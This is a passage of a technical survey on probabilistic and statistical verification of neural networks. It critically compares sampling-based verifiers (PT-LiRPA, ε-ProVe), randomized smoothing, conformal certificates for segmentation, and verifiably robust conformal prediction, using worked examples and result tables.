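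Estimating ranges from samples makes the method unsound, because a sampled range always lies inside the true one and CROWN's upper line is valid only between the limits used to draw it. In f⁺, the spike comes from a unit that is active on only five in 100,000 uniform inputs. A verifier that estimated this unit's range from 1,000 samples would have about a 95% chance of getting only negative values. In that case, it would treat the unit as always inactive and return the bound f⁺(x) ≤ 1.5 for every input, although f⁺(1, 1) = 3. In this small network, interval arithmetic would give the unit's exact range and avoid the error, but it is rarely exact in later layers.

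The two-level guarantee determines the number of samples, with the largest sampled value as the threshold. That guarantee covers one limit at one unit, but the verifier relies on all the limits holding at once. If each of 1,000 units had a range that failed for a different 0.1% of inputs, every input would put one unit outside its range.

The two-level guarantee also does not limit how far a value can fall outside the sampled range. The paper therefore bounds this distance using extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Even a small distance can matter. In f⁺, the largest sampled input to the spike unit would typically be about −0.07, which is only 0.09 below the true maximum of 0.02, but a weight of 100 turns that 0.02 into an extra 2 in the output.

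In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR networks, PT-LiRPA certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as deterministic verifiers did, with at least 99% confidence. Its certified perturbations were also up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN's and up to 2.26 times as large as those from randomized smoothing. Some of the gain over deterministic verifiers must come from the weaker guarantee, since a deterministic verifier has to account for inputs that sampling misses. The paper presents PT-LiRPA as a complement to deterministic verifiers, for competition problems on which they return no answer.

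#### Sampled boxes

PT-LiRPA grew out of earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024) wanted to find which parts of an input set are safe, so that developers could retrain a network where it fails. Finding all the safe parts exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting every solution to an NP problem.

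ε-ProVe draws n random inputs from a box and runs the network on them. If the property holds for all of them, it lists the box as safe. If all of them violate the property, it lists the box as unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests both halves the same way, until the boxes reach a minimum size. It doesn't compute any bounds from the weights.

ε-ProVe loses soundness when it calls a box safe because none of its samples violated the property. With 3,500 samples per box, Marzari and colleagues claim 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of every listed box is safe. On f⁺, the first 3,500 samples would miss the spike about 91% of the time, and ε-ProVe would then list the whole square as safe. At least 99.5% of the square would be safe, but the list would include the corner that violates the property.

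The sample size has to account for every box tested, but the paper's theorem counts only the boxes that the method lists. A sample of 3,500 is still large enough for up to about 41,000 tests.

| Network | Inputs | Safe share, ε-ProVe | Time | Safe share, reference | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 78.5% | 0.4 s | 79.1%, exact | 234 min |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 64.7% | 61 s | 67.6%, a million samples | 0.6 s |
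| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 97.5% | 27 s | 99.3%, a million samples | 0.6 s |

On two further networks, ε-ProVe listed the whole input set as safe, and a deterministic verifier confirmed this. Plain sampling estimates the safe share of the input set faster and more accurately than ε-ProVe, but ε-ProVe also locates the safe boxes. Multiplying ε-ProVe's totals by 0.995 turns them into lower bounds, which lowers the ACAS Xu figure from 97.5% to 97.0%.

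### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced randomized smoothing as a defence for classifiers in 2019. It replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the network gives a label with probability p above ½ under this noise, the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every input within a distance

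r = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and distance is measured in the ℓ₂ norm.

The reason is that a small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. For a given p, the worst case is a network that gives the label on one side of a flat boundary, and an attacker who moves the input straight towards the other side. After a move of length d, the label still has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, a move of 0.1 lowers the probability from 75% to about 61%. It reaches 50% at a distance of 0.169, which is the certified radius.

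The method does not need the weights and uses sampling only to estimate p. With high confidence over those samples, the certificate covers every input in the ball, including any an attacker picks.

However, the certificate does not apply to the original network. The network may still change its label at some input in the ball, as long as most noisy copies of that input keep the label. To benefit from the guarantee, the user has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each prediction. The conformal certificate applies to the network as it is, after a single pass, but only for inputs drawn at random:

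- Smoothing: for every input in the ball, the noise-averaged network keeps its label.
- Conformal: for a random input from the ball, the original network keeps its label with probability at least 1 − δ.

#### A comparison on segmentation

Hashemi and colleagues compared the two approaches on the Cityscapes network described earlier. SegCertify (2021) extends smoothing to segmentation. It certifies a pixel if its most common label has probability at least τ under the noise, and abstains otherwise. All certified pixels therefore have the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), and a statistical correction makes their certificates hold simultaneously. Its 2024 successor, AdaptiveCertify, abstains less often because it can use a coarser class instead. The table shows the average share of pixels that each method could not certify.

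| σ | τ | Radius | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Conformal box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.169 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.223 | 14% | 10% | 0.068% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.337 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.411 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.543 | 22% | 18% | 0.073% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.822 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

In every row of the table, the conformal method leaves at least 70 times fewer pixels uncertified. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ and that theirs assumes a distribution for the perturbation, but they still use the table to judge which method leaves fewer pixels uncertified.

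In this comparison, the noise in the smoothing test is between 1,500 and 3,700 times as large per colour value as in the conformal test. Smoothing adds noise to every colour value with a standard deviation σ of 64 to 128 brightness steps out of 255, while the conformal test typically changes each value by less than a tenth of a step. A segmentation network can easily keep its labels under a change too small to see but lose many of them in heavy noise.

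Smoothing uses heavy noise because its guarantee must hold for the worst input in the ball. The two methods therefore do different tasks, and the table comes closer to measuring how much more the worst-case guarantee requires than to ranking the methods.

### Prediction sets that stay valid under attack

Deterministic bounds and conformal prediction can also be combined in the opposite order. Conformal prediction is normally used to give a set of labels that contains the true label with probability at least 1 − δ. An attacker who alters the image can push the true label out of this set. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues, 2024) uses a verifier to enlarge the set just enough to restore the guarantee.

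Suppose the score is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to a label, and the calibrated threshold is 0.8. The ordinary set then keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.2. The attacker may have moved the image by up to a distance ε, so the original lies in a ball of radius ε around the received image. The first variant uses the verifier to find how high each label's probability could be in that ball, and keeps every label that could reach 0.2. If the label 1 has a probability of 0.15 on the received image but could reach 0.25 nearby, the set keeps it. The enlarged set for the altered image contains the true label whenever the ordinary set for the original image does, so the coverage is still at least 1 − δ.

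The second variant applies the verifier during calibration. It replaces each calibration score with an upper bound on the worst score in the ball around the calibration image, which raises the threshold to, say, 0.9. New images then need only an ordinary forward pass. The first variant gave slightly smaller prediction sets in the experiments, but it has to run the verifier on every new image.

Earlier methods used randomized smoothing for the same purpose. The first, from 2021, had a flawed guarantee, and the correction published in 2023 often returned sets containing every possible label. Jeary and colleagues tested their two variants on three image datasets, using a gradient attack and a target coverage of 90%. Coverage stayed above the target for both variants, with much smaller sets than the smoothing methods returned, while ordinary conformal prediction fell below it. Unlike smoothing,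 their approach also works for numerical predictions and for any type of perturbation the verifier supports. Computing the bounds took about 0.5 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for the larger CIFAR-100 network.

This guarantee concerns the true label, which nobody knows when the image arrives, whereas verification checks whether the network's output has a required property. The prediction set can be valid even if the attack changes the network's label, because it may contain both the old label and the new one. A network that gives the same wrong label throughout the ball would pass a robustness check, but its prediction set would be correct only if it included the true label.

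The calibration step of the second variant carries over to verification. It matches the earlier suggestion to score each calibration image by a verifier's upper bound on its worst case. Hashemi and colleagues later presented their method as an extension of conformal robustness analysis from classification to segmentation, but they sample perturbations instead of bounding the worst one.
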